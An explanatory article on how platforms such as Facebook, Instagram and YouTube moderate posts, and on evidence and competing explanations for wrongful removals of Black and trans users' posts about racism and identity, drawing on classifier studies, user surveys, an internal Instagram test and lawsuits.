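# Wrongful removal of posts about racism and identity: content moderation errors against Black and trans users

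## How posts are moderated and what counts as a wrongful removal

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps up, shows to fewer people or takes down. Large platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok use a mixture of software, user reports and paid human reviewers. All three make mistakes, so some abuse stays up and some harmless posts are taken down, including posts in which people describe racism they have experienced or talk about being trans. Black and trans users have complained for years that their posts are wrongly removed more often than other people's. Testing that complaint requires knowing how moderation works and what each number measures, because several different measurements are called bias.

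### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a Black woman who works in a shop writes on Facebook: "A customer told me today that Black people are all thieves. I smiled, finished my shift and cried in the car." Her post would go through the moderation process that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has publicly described.

Moderation starts with a platform's written rules, which Meta calls its Community Standards. Platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, and the rest to remove content that someone had reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

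Software checks posts first. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system uses that prediction to determine whether to delete the post, demote it in other people's feeds, send it to a human reviewer, or leave it alone. Most removals happen automatically. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) states that, for most types of violation, the company's software found more than 90% of offending content before any user reported it.

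If the software leaves the shop worker's post alone, another user can still flag it (report it for review or removal). Flags have mattered more since January 2025, when Meta decided to focus its automatic searches on illegal and severe violations and to wait more often for a report before acting on the rest. Meta gave its own error rate as a reason, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that one to two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. A flag does not guarantee that a person will look at the post, because software also handles user reports wherever it can analyse the post by itself (Meta, 2024).

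Human reviewers handle the posts that the software cannot settle. Meta ranks these posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so a post about a bad day at work that few people are sharing would probably wait. Each reviewer works through a queue and can pass hard cases to specialists. Reviewers sometimes get extra information about particular words because, as Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) notes, one person may use a historical racial slur as an attack and another as a form of self-empowerment. Their decisions then become training examples for the software, so a reviewer's mistake can affect how it treats later posts.

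In March 2026 Meta announced another change in the balance between people and software, a phased shift to more advanced AI systems. It will give these systems priority only where they consistently outperform its existing methods in tests. People will still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports good early results. In one test on sexual solicitation, the systems found over twice as many violations and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The reported results cover scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech.

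When a post fails moderation, the platform may remove it, suspend the whole account, or impose a shadowban, which reduces how many people see a user's posts without removing them, often without notice. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, explains why users struggle to detect shadowbans. Likes and comments stop completely after a removal, and a friend can confirm that the post is gone, but a shadowban only makes likes and comments fall, which also happens when an audience loses interest or the platform changes its ranking formula. Any count that relies on what users noticed will therefore miss many shadowbans.

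The European Union's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to tell users when it removes or restricts their posts, and why, unless the posts are deceptive bulk advertising (Council of the European Union, 2022). Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform, and a person must help review complaints about automated decisions. By February 2026, users had appealed against 165 million decisions in this way, and platforms had reversed 30% of them.

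A user who loses the appeal can turn to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that period, the Centre examined 77 removals for hate speech and disagreed with the platform in 35 (45%). It also examined 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and disagreed in 1,006 (70%). These are not error rates for moderation in general, since people mostly appeal decisions that look wrong to them, but they show that platforms make many errors of both kinds under the same policy. The Centre could rarely review account suspensions properly, because platforms supplied the necessary content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

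### How a score becomes a decision

The model that makes the prediction is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Its makers train it on a large collection of posts that people have labelled, for instance as "toxic" or "not toxic", instead of writing rules for recognising abuse. The program scores each post, and where the score differs from the human label, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring later scores for similar wording closer to the label. After many rounds, the program can score posts that no one has labelled, using only the patterns of wording that went with the labels in its training data. If the labellers made consistent mistakes, or the collection contained very few examples of some harmless kind of post, the scores will reflect those flaws.

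The output is a toxicity score, usually between 0 and 1. The system acts only on posts that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. For example, the Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for a website comment system, rejects comments that score above 0.8 unless the site's owner changes that setting. A comment that scores 0.75 would pass at this default, but would count as toxic at 0.7, the threshold many researchers use. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts.

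### Perspective API and what replaces it

Both of those thresholds apply to scores from Perspective API, the standard toxicity scorer for most of a decade. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service that scores text sent by developers' programs. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Perspective also scores text for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

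Perspective scores each text in isolation, so a sentence gets the same score regardless of who wrote it or whom it addresses. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let labellers mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

According to documentation that a user quoted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading because Jigsaw adjusted the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a higher share than on any real website. It is safer to treat a higher score as a reason for greater suspicion than as the exact share of people who would find a comment toxic.

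Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company says it is ending the service because AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and its own mission has moved to other problems. It offers no direct help with moving to another service.

No single product takes its place. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes a general move toward large language models that are given the rules as text. Some are general-purpose models. Others are guard models, which are language models trained to classify whether a text breaks a safety policy, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard from the research institute AllenAI. OpenAI also offers a free moderation service. With ShieldGemma, a moderator supplies a post and a policy in ordinary English, and the model returns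 the probability that the post breaks the policy. Chance and Chang still use a threshold, set at 0.5, to turn that probability into a verdict.

Moderating with prompts appeals to sites because each can write its own rules. Discourse, which makes forum software, decided to replace its toxicity classifier with prompts that administrators can edit, after the old models had flagged too many posts on forums with looser norms. But whoever writes the prompt now defines abuse, and can change that definition without leaving a record. Older data also remains in use, since Detoxify, the most popular open substitute, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released. Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier has both a fixed version that others can check later and a clear statement of what it measures.

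Perspective's closure affects research more than it affects Facebook, which uses models Meta builds itself. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and much of what researchers know about skewed toxicity scores comes from testing it. These tests show how a widely used classifier treated certain kinds of text, but they don't measure how often any particular platform removed posts. Nobody will be able to rerun them after December, although Hartmann and colleagues have archived the scores of 5.9 million texts.

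### Wrong by the platform's own rules

A false positive is a post or account that a moderation system acts against even though it doesn't break the rules. Facebook's removal of the shop worker's post as hate speech would be a false positive if its rules allow people to recount what a racist said to them. A false negative is a rule-breaking post that the system leaves up. An example would be if the customer posted the same claim about Black people as an opinion and Facebook didn't remove it.

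Both definitions take the platform's rules as given. If an unfair rule clearly forbids a post, removing it is not a false positive, and an objection to the removal is an objection to the rule. Both also assume that the rules settle whether a post is allowed, which they often don't. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy, as Chance and Chang summarise it, prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A post in which a Black writer affectionately greets friends with a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use among themselves in solidarity, seems to fall under both clauses. Such a post is in a gray area, where the written rules give no clear answer and two careful reviewers can disagree without either making a mistake. When a study labels every post either "harmful" or "harmless", its error rates depend on which label it gives these posts.

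Even with clear cases, the error rate depends on the denominator. The false positive rate is the share of *harmless posts* that the system wrongly flags or removes. Meta publishes precision, the share of *removals* that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers measure it by relabelling a sample of removed posts, sometimes in pairs with a third person to break ties. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for that quarter, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The same report put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This second figure is so low mainly because it divides the same mistakes by all posts, nearly all of which are harmless and stay up. It could still mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. By mid-2026, precision was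 around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that moderation is biased against a group may mean that more of its posts are removed, that more are removed *wrongly*, or that its harmless posts have a higher false positive rate, so a member who breaks no rule is more likely than other people to have a post removed. In an invented example that shows the difference, groups A, B and C each write 10,000 posts, and the system catches 80% of the harmful posts in every group.

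| Group | Harmful posts | False positive rate | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | All removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1% | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| B | 200 | 2% | 160 | 196 | 356 |
| C | 400 | 1% | 320 | 96 | 416 |

For group A, the system removes 160 of the 200 harmful posts (80%) and 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones (1%), for a total of 258 removals.

Group C loses the most posts, 416, but only because its members wrote twice as many harmful posts. Their harmless posts are removed at the same rate as those of group A. The system treats group B worst, removing its harmless posts at twice the rate of anyone else's. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly pick C. Removal counts alone therefore cannot show bias, but they cannot rule it out either, since B also loses more posts than A and that whole difference consists of mistakes.

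Counting only the wrongful removals gives the right answer here because the two groups write the same number of posts. If A wrote 30,000 posts instead of 10,000, with everything else in proportion, it would have 294 wrongful removals to B's 196, even though each harmless post in A would still be half as likely to be removed as one in B. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) similarly notes that when the company removes more content overall, the number of mistakes rises even if its precision stays the same.

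Precision is also misleading. Groups A and C have the same false positive rate, but mistakes make up 38% of removals in A and 23% in C because C has more harmful posts for the system to remove correctly. Pooling all three groups gives a false positive rate of 1.3%, which hides group B's rate of 2%.

The example also assumes a catch rate of 80% for everyone, but catch rates vary in real systems. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when only false positives are reported. A fair comparison must also include false negatives, because a system that could not interpret a language and flagged nothing in it would have a false positive rate of zero but give that language's speakers no protection from abuse.

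Calculating a false positive rate for Black or trans users requires a sample of posts judged harmless, including those the platform left up, and knowledge of who wrote them. Meta calculates its precision figures from removed posts and publishes one average per platform. Without the necessary data, some outside researchers survey users about what they lost. These surveys find more removals among Black and trans users, but they rely on people's own accounts of whether a post broke the rules. Other researchers run texts of known origin through a classifier. This gives a proper false positive rate for the classifier, but leaves out the flags, reviewers and appeals that also affect whether a post is removed.

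## Four explanations of the removals

Suppose Facebook removes the shop worker's post about the customer who called Black people thieves. An engineer might blame the software, which gave a high score to a sentence containing "Black people" and "thieves". A civil rights lawyer might blame the rules, or the hurried reviewer who applied them. The company's lawyer might answer that one mistake proves nothing about race, and a free-speech campaigner might ask why Facebook was scanning for such posts at all. All four could be right about this post, but they disagree about why such removals would affect Black and trans users more often, and therefore about what platforms should change.

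### Software that scores words

Researchers who study classifiers trace the problem to training data. If a collection of labelled posts contains the word "gay" mostly in insults, training will raise the score of any text that contains the word. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Dixon and colleagues described this effect in 2018 and proposed measuring it with artificial test sentences. Sap and colleagues added in 2019 that the labels can also be at fault. They studied tweets in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Labellers were less likely to mark these tweets as offensive when told the writer's probable dialect.

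On this account, the bias is a defect in a tool that engineers can repair. They can add the kinds of harmless examples missing from the training data, give labellers more context, and test each new version on texts that differ only in the group they mention.

Sabadin and colleagues go further, arguing that moderation systems judge harm by vocabulary and surface form when they should judge it by what a message does. For example, a message like "don't tell your mum about our chats" isolates a 13-year-old from the people who could protect her if it comes from an unknown adult, but is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A system that scores each text in isolation can't distinguish the two cases because the words are identical.

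The same weakness would explain why platforms both remove harmless posts by members of minority groups and leave up abuse aimed at those groups, two complaints that usually appear separately. Harmless posts often share words with abuse, while a politely worded attack may contain no suspicious words. More data of the same kind would not be enough to fix this. African American English is a form of English, the language for which developers have the most data, so Sabadin and colleagues conclude that part of the problem is what models learn from the data.

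Their remedy is still a hypothesis. They showed that five existing systems are worse than native speakers at telling hateful statements from harmless look-alikes, but they did not build a system that judges behaviour and show that it does better. All three authors disclose ties to a company that develops such systems. They also acknowledge that software that needs the surrounding conversation has to analyse more of people's ordinary private speech.

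### Rules and the people who enforce them

A perfectly accurate classifier removes exactly what the rules forbid. That is no help to someone whose complaint is about the rules.

A trans survey participant wrote "Men are trash" in a Facebook post about having been sexually assaulted, and Facebook removed it (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021, *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*). If the rules forbid insulting people because of their gender, a better classifier will remove such posts more reliably. Haimson and colleagues argue that such a post differs from an insult aimed at trans people, because trans people have far less power than men as a group. They therefore consider it a gray area, and object that platforms often treat criticism of a dominant group the same way as attacks on a marginalised one.

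They therefore reject accuracy as the main goal. They want platforms to "embrace" the gray area instead of forcing every post in it into a choice between allowed and prohibited. For example, a platform could blur or label a post, or apply different standards in a private support group than in a public feed. They also want Black and trans people to help write the policies, and would not accept a jury of ordinary users as a substitute. Trans people make up less than 1% of the US population, so most juries would include none, and a jury could make the same mistakes as the platform.

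Díaz and Hecht-Felella (2021) make a broader charge in *Double Standards in Social Media Content Moderation*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. They argue that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter write broad, vague rules when mistakes will hurt marginalised groups, and narrow rules when mistakes would hurt powerful ones. Facebook's ban on praise and support for ISIS was so broad that journalists and activists lost posts. But its rule against white supremacy covered only explicit calls for white nationalism or white separatism. Facebook's own civil rights audit confirmed in 2020 that people could express the same ideology in other words without breaking the rule.

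Platforms can also decline to apply a rule they already have. In 2019 the journalist Carlos Maza complained that a popular YouTuber had repeatedly mocked him with racist and homophobic insults. YouTube first found no violation. After a public outcry it stopped the YouTuber from earning advertising money, but it lifted that penalty in August 2020.

The choice of how many mistakes to tolerate can be political. Díaz and Hecht-Felella cite a Twitter employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who said the company accepted some restriction of ordinary Arabic speakers and journalists to fight ISIS. The employee said it would not accept a similar campaign against white supremacy that restricted American users and Republican politicians. If that account is right, the harm to Arabic speakers came from a decision about which users it was acceptable to restrict by mistake, and better software would not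 have changed that decision.

The people who carry out the rules also make errors. Reviewers under pressure to clear a queue may rely on intuition, and some employers make labellers risk losing pay if they disagree with the majority. A labeller who recognises a harmless in-group joke then has a financial reason to mark it as abuse if they expect most others to.

Díaz and Hecht-Felella rely mainly on users' reports, journalism and work by campaign groups, because platforms publish so little. Their cases show that companies have made choices favouring powerful users, but not how often those choices led to the removal of posts by Black or trans users. Much of their detail is about Muslims and Arabic speakers.

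### Different posts under the same rules

Groups may also lose different numbers of posts because they post different things. The best-known recent argument of this kind concerns political groups. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues published in *Nature*. They randomly sampled 9,000 of 100,000 Twitter users who had shared US election hashtags in October 2020. Half the sample had used a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

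In the month before the election, the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, so the ratio of 4.4 to 1 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Conservatives could object that the professional fact-checkers who rated those sites lean left, so the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The difference in sharing remained, even when only Republicans rated the sites.

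The researchers then simulated a politically neutral policy that gave every user a 1% chance of suspension for each low-quality link they shared, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*. This policy would have suspended 2.41 times as many Trump-hashtag users as Biden-hashtag users. The real gap was larger, but bias does not necessarily explain the difference. The size of the simulated gap depends on the 1% the researchers chose, and the Trump group also contained more accounts that looked like bots, which is another reason to suspend them. Mosleh claims only that unequal sanctions are "not diagnostic of bias one way or the other".

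A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes instead of expert judges. Community Notes is a programme on X (formerly Twitter) that flags a post as misleading when a diverse set of users agrees that it is. It flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on X.

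Neither study measured race or gender, so applying this argument to them is an inference. The logic still applies, since group C in the earlier table lost the most posts but suffered no more errors than group A. But explaining Black or trans users' removals this way would require separate evidence that they break the rules more often, comparable to the link counts by Mosleh and colleagues.

Mosleh and colleagues treat race differently. They distinguish disparate treatment, in which a company treats people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule adversely affects one group more than others. They defend the disparate impact of rules against misinformation because reducing misinformation is a legitimate goal. They contrast this with an employer who selects staff by a factor that correlates with race but has nothing to do with the job. Removing a harmless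 post about racism is more like what the employer does, because it doesn't reduce abuse.

The argument is stronger against surveys. Haimson and colleagues asked people about removals "for reasons you disagreed with", so every participant believed the platform was wrong, and the researchers could not see the posts. They nevertheless concluded that platforms had mostly been right to remove conservatives' posts, and that Black and trans users' posts had mostly followed the rules or fallen into a gray area. A sceptic can ask why they gave one group's objections more weight than another's. The researchers answer that they compared each description with the platforms' policies, and a post in which someone comes out as trans is different from a false claim about Covid-19. But the descriptions came from the people whose posts were removed, who might have left out whatever caused the removal. The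 researchers also acknowledge that they are all politically liberal.

YouTube has made a related argument in court, saying that it applies its guidelines to everyone equally. In Newman v. Google, a group of creators of colour sued its parent company for breaking that promise. The court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2022) found that they had not adequately alleged that YouTube's algorithm treated them differently because of their personal characteristics. Courthouse News reported that, at a later hearing, Judge Vince Chhabria distinguished whether YouTube had wrongly restricted the creators' videos from whether it had treated white creators differently, two questions that campaigners often treat as one.

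One of the disputed videos was a make-up tutorial on how to look like Donald Trump, in which the creator mentioned the Ku Klux Klan and described the shades as colours of white supremacy. According to Gizmodo, Chhabria thought those words might have triggered the removal. The algorithm could therefore have been wrong about the video without any racial discrimination.

Chhabria dismissed the case again in 2023, although he had called it plausible that YouTube discriminated by race when applying its guidelines. The creators lost because they offered too few examples and comparisons, so the ruling does not show that YouTube treats people equally.

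The same law firm had sued YouTube on behalf of conservatives, LGBTQ creators and people of colour. In *Court Doesn’t Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that a platform cannot discriminate against every group at once. This is true of all users taken together, but several groups can each have a higher false positive rate than the remaining users, and for different reasons.

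### Too much removal for everyone

Free-speech advocates focus on the total number of mistakes, regardless of whom they affect. Meta took this position in January 2025, when it cut back automated enforcement and loosened some of its rules. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, argued that it was wrong for people to be able to say things "on TV or the floor of Congress, but not on our platforms". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) called the looser rules promising and expected the cut in automated flagging to enhance their effect.

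This position is compatible with concern for minorities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group that has criticised automated moderation for more than a decade, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging causes mistakes and pointed to reports that these mistakes had affected LGBTQ posts. It believes that communities persecuted offline are often disproportionately censored online too, so they have the most to gain from restraint in moderation. It cites a 2020 document according to which algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic were wrong 77% of the time.

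For example, groups A and B in the earlier table have false positive rates of 1% and 2%. If the platform halved both rates by removing less, it would wrongly remove 50 fewer of every 10,000 harmless posts from group A and 100 fewer from group B. The group that suffers most from mistakes would gain most, although its false positive rate would still be twice the other group's.

FIRE and EFF agree that automated moderation removes too much, but they disagree about whether platforms have too many rules against hate. Within days of its first statement, EFF condemned Meta's new rules because they let users call people mentally ill on the basis of their gender or sexual orientation. It still favoured less automation, provided that Meta hired enough qualified reviewers and made appeals work.

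Waiting for users to report abuse also has drawbacks. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who worked on online harassment, told Fortune (2025) that by the time someone has reported a post and Meta has reviewed it, the post has done most of its harm. Haimson and colleagues warn that people may report posts for offending their own sexist or homophobic norms. Replacing software with user reports could therefore replace one source of bias with another.

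### How the explanations combine

These explanations are largely compatible. The software may be faulty because prejudiced or poorly informed people labelled its training data. Díaz and Hecht-Felella accept the research on biased classifiers and also criticise the rules. EFF blames both automation and unequal enforcement.

Differences in what people post can also turn a general weakness in the software into a disparity between groups. In another invented example, a classifier that has no information about who wrote a post wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts about racism and 1% of other harmless posts. Black users write about racism in 20% of their harmless posts, and white users in 2%. The classifier then removes 2.8% of Black users' harmless posts (2% for posts about racism plus 0.8% for the rest) and about 1.2% of white users'. Black users' false positive rate is more than twice as high,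 even though the classifier treats identical posts the same way and Black users have not broken more rules.

YouTube could therefore be keeping its promise of equal application even if the creators' complaint is justified. The explanation that the groups post different things also leaves open whether the extra removals are mistakes. They may be correct if one group posts more abuse, but they are mistakes if it posts more harmless material of a kind that the system handles badly.

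### The points in dispute

As the earlier table showed, removal counts cannot settle whether the disparity in removals reflects a disparity in errors. Surveys can settle it only if someone other than the post's author checks the posts against the rules. Even then, people who object to the rules will not accept the result as final. Haimson and colleagues would count the removal of "Men are trash" as a loss the platform should prevent, even where a rule clearly forbids the post.

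Testing a classifier examines only one stage of moderation. If a classifier treated Black and white users' harmless posts equally but Black users still lost more of them, the likely cause would be the people who report and review posts, or rules that treat every race identically. Each cause needs a different fix. Retraining a model, for example, does not stop a hostile user from reporting trans people's posts.

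A newer language model that receives the rules as text might recognise that the shop worker is reporting what a customer said. Sabadin and colleagues found some support for this. In nine of eleven languages, including English, two larger guard models separated hate from harmless look-alikes better than a small one did. In English, even the best model remained well below native speakers. Critics of the rules themselves have less reason for hope, because a model that understands an unfair rule perfectly will also enforce it more consistently.

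The simplest way to reduce wrongful removals is to raise the threshold for removing a post, but Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for its speakers, who may be the targets of the abuse that gets through. A more accurate model could reduce both wrongful removals and missed abuse, and labels or blurring might keep some borderline posts online without showing them to everyone.

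## Do Black and trans users lose more posts and accounts?

In a US survey that Haimson and colleagues ran in autumn 2020, trans people reported losing more posts and accounts than other users did. Black people reported losing more accounts, but chance could explain the smaller difference in posts. How much we can learn from the survey about wrongful removals depends on whom they recruited and what they asked.

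### A survey of 909 Americans

The researchers recruited 909 adults through Prolific, a company that pays people to answer surveys. A random sample of that size would probably have contained fewer than ten trans people, so they recruited extra trans and non-binary people, other LGBTQ people and members of racial minorities. They also added conservatives, partly because the other groups lean liberal and partly because early results suggested that conservatives were losing a lot of content. The sample included 151 trans, 250 Black and 155 conservative participants. It can be used to compare groups, but not to estimate overall rates in the US population.

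Participants reported whether a social media site had taken down any of their content in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with", and whether a site had taken down their account for such reasons. Among trans participants, 46% had lost content and 19% had lost an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender (non-trans) participants. Among Black participants, 16% had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants.

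The groups also differed in age, income, education and politics, so the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how one characteristic relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 46% corresponds to odds of 0.85 and 26% to odds of 0.35, a ratio of about 2.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and if the 95% interval around a ratio includes 1, chance remains a reasonable explanation. After adjustment, the ratio for trans participants' content was 3.22.

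| Comparison | Content removed: odds ratio (95% interval) | Account removed: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trans and other participants | 3.22 (2.06 to 5.07) | 4.01 (2.14 to 7.55) |
| Black and white participants | 1.43 (0.99 to 2.06) | 2.51 (1.51 to 4.17) |
| Conservatives and moderates | 1.77 (1.04 to 3.01) | 2.94 (1.48 to 5.94) |

The interval for the odds ratio for Black participants losing content only just includes 1. The survey results are consistent with no racial difference in lost posts, but also with Black users having twice the odds of losing one, so they are not evidence that platforms treat the two groups' posts equally.

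The ratio for Black participants' accounts is higher than the 1.7 calculated from the raw percentages (16% and 10%), probably because of how participants were recruited. Only 8% of Black participants were trans, compared with 20% of everyone else, and conservatives were half as common among Black participants as among the rest. Trans people and conservatives reported many removals, which raised the average for participants who were not Black and hid part of the racial gap.

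### What each group lost

A second survey asked people who had lost a post or an account to describe what happened. The researchers analysed 207 responses from trans, Black and conservative participants, most of whom came from Prolific or another survey company. Two researchers read each person's answers and recorded which kinds of content the person had lost. The table shows how many people in each group described losing each kind. Some people belong to more than one group.

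| Kind of content | Trans (66 people) | Black (100) | Conservative (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About racial justice or racism | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Critical of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Removed as adult although it followed the rules | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Clearly false information | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 5 | 7 |

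Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost a post about racism, compared with two of the other 107 participants. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.08, with a wide interval of roughly 1.3 to 34 because the counts are so small. One participant said Facebook had removed a post about the murder of George Floyd as hate speech, and another said Tumblr had taken down a carefully written post about Black Lives Matter. But most Black participants described losing other kinds of content, and as many had lost adult content that broke the rules as had lost posts about racism.

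The most distinctive loss among trans participants was content that platforms had wrongly classed as adult. Conservative participants more often described losing posts that made false claims, discussed Covid-19 or contained offensive material.

Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost content that broke the rules, while Black and trans participants mostly lost harmless or gray-area content. The counts support this contrast. If false information, hate speech and rule-breaking adult content count as clear violations, at most 31 of the 70 conservatives (44%) described one, compared with at most 19% of Black and 9% of trans participants. These are upper limits because one person can appear in several rows. Still, this means more than half of the conservatives had lost something else, such as a political post, which is harder to judge from a description.

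### From a disputed removal to a false positive

The researchers could not see the posts or confirm that they had been removed. Some removals also weren't the platform's decision. Of 200 people who had lost content, 45 said that another user acting as a moderator or administrator had removed it, and 27 did not know who had. A volunteer who runs a Reddit group can delete a post for breaking the group's own rules, and such a deletion is not evidence about Reddit's classifiers.

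The survey also recorded whether participants had lost any posts or accounts, without adjusting for how much they posted. If every harmless post had a 0.2% chance of wrongful removal, regardless of who wrote it, someone who wrote 100 posts a year would have an 18% chance of losing at least one, compared with 45% for someone who wrote 300. If trans participants posted three times as often as cisgender participants, that alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the survey.

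Different attitudes could also produce a gap. The question covered only removals that people disagreed with. If two groups lose the same number of posts but one more readily accepts the platform's reasons, that group will report fewer removals.

Verdicts on rule-breaking also depend on who makes them. Both of Haimson's coders were liberal, like the rest of the team, which included LGBTQ researchers but no Black ones. The coders tried to consider each answer without regard to the participant's politics. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), people from different groups judged identical comments and disagreed about which should be removed. The estimated chance of asking for removal was 39% for Asian participants, 35% for Black participants and 33% for Hispanic participants. Lesbian, gay and bisexual participants asked for removal slightly more often than others (33% compared with 31%). Participants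 in that study gave their own preferences, whereas Haimson's coders applied written policies, but the results are a reason to have people from several groups check any sample of disputed posts.

The clearest racial difference was in lost accounts, but most of the evidence about harmless content concerns lost posts. Haimson and colleagues found no significant group differences in account problems such as hacking or suspected fake names, so they infer that people lost accounts because of what they had posted. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the Black participants who lost accounts had followed the rules.

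### Other surveys

Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, asked similar questions in a survey of people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. They analysed responses from the 627 people who passed all three attention checks. About 13% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14% believed it had suppressed something by showing it to fewer people.

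The results for race partly match the American ones. Five of 45 Black respondents (11%) reported a removal, almost the same share as white respondents (12%). Black respondents reported more suppression (20% compared with 12.5%). They were also more likely to have posted about politics, minority experiences or other subjects that earlier research had linked to removals.

The British survey by Ungless and colleagues included too few trans people to confirm or refute the large gap that Haimson and colleagues found. It found no significant difference in removals for trans people, but only 20 respondents were trans. Five of them (25%) appear to have reported a removal, about twice the rate in the whole sample, but in a group that small the difference could be due to chance. Results for other small groups were also erratic, with 22% of bisexual respondents but only two of 44 gay respondents reporting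 a removal.

Haimson and colleagues also cite a report from the online newsletter Salty, which found evidence that women of colour experienced more censorship on social media than the general population. They thank Salty's research group for conversations that informed their own study, so the two sources are not wholly independent. Salty's finding concerns women of colour as a whole, and it does not show how many of the removed posts had followed the rules.

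### The internal test at Instagram

Facebook's researchers could see what happened to accounts without relying on users' memories. In mid-2019 they tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts over bullying and other violations. Under those rules, US users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white. Two current employees and one former employee described the test to NBC News. Its July 2020 story is available from Elinfonet as *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say*.

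The employees said managers told the researchers to keep the results from colleagues and to stop studying racial bias in the system. Instagram then adopted a slightly different version of the rules and did not let the researchers test it. Facebook did not deny telling some researchers to stop, but said their methods were flawed. Alex Schultz, a Facebook vice-president, told The Hill that the company had not ignored the research and had set additional standards for studying bias rigorously (*Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*).

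The 50% figure describes the proposed rules, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the version Instagram adopted. It is also a relative difference, so rates of 2 and 3 disabled accounts per 1,000 would fit it, and so would rates of 20 and 30. Most importantly, it covers all the accounts that the system would have disabled, rightly or wrongly. The gap could therefore come from more frequent rule-breaking, as it did for group C in the invented three-group example. Ruling that out would have required checking the disabled accounts for violations.

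Facebook's complaint about the method has some basis. The researchers could not ask users about their race, so they used "multicultural affinity", an advertising category that Facebook assigned to people based on their behaviour. A white fan of Black musicians might fall into the African American category, and a Black user with other interests might not. Random errors like these would make a real racial gap look smaller, but the errors may not have been random. If the moderation system penalised slang or subjects that also placed people in the category, the test would have measured that penalty, which would affect many Black users but also some white ones.

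The employees accepted that the category was imperfect but said they had few alternatives. They also objected that Facebook was willing to sort users by ethnic affinity to sell advertising but not to study bias. The independent auditors Facebook hired in 2018 to examine its civil rights record later said the company had not told them the details of its research on how its algorithms harmed minorities, according to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald.

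### Creators who sued YouTube

Two groups of creators sued YouTube, and judges permanently dismissed both cases in 2023. Both judges based their rulings on what the creators had alleged, so neither case reached a trial that could have tested how YouTube's software treated different groups.

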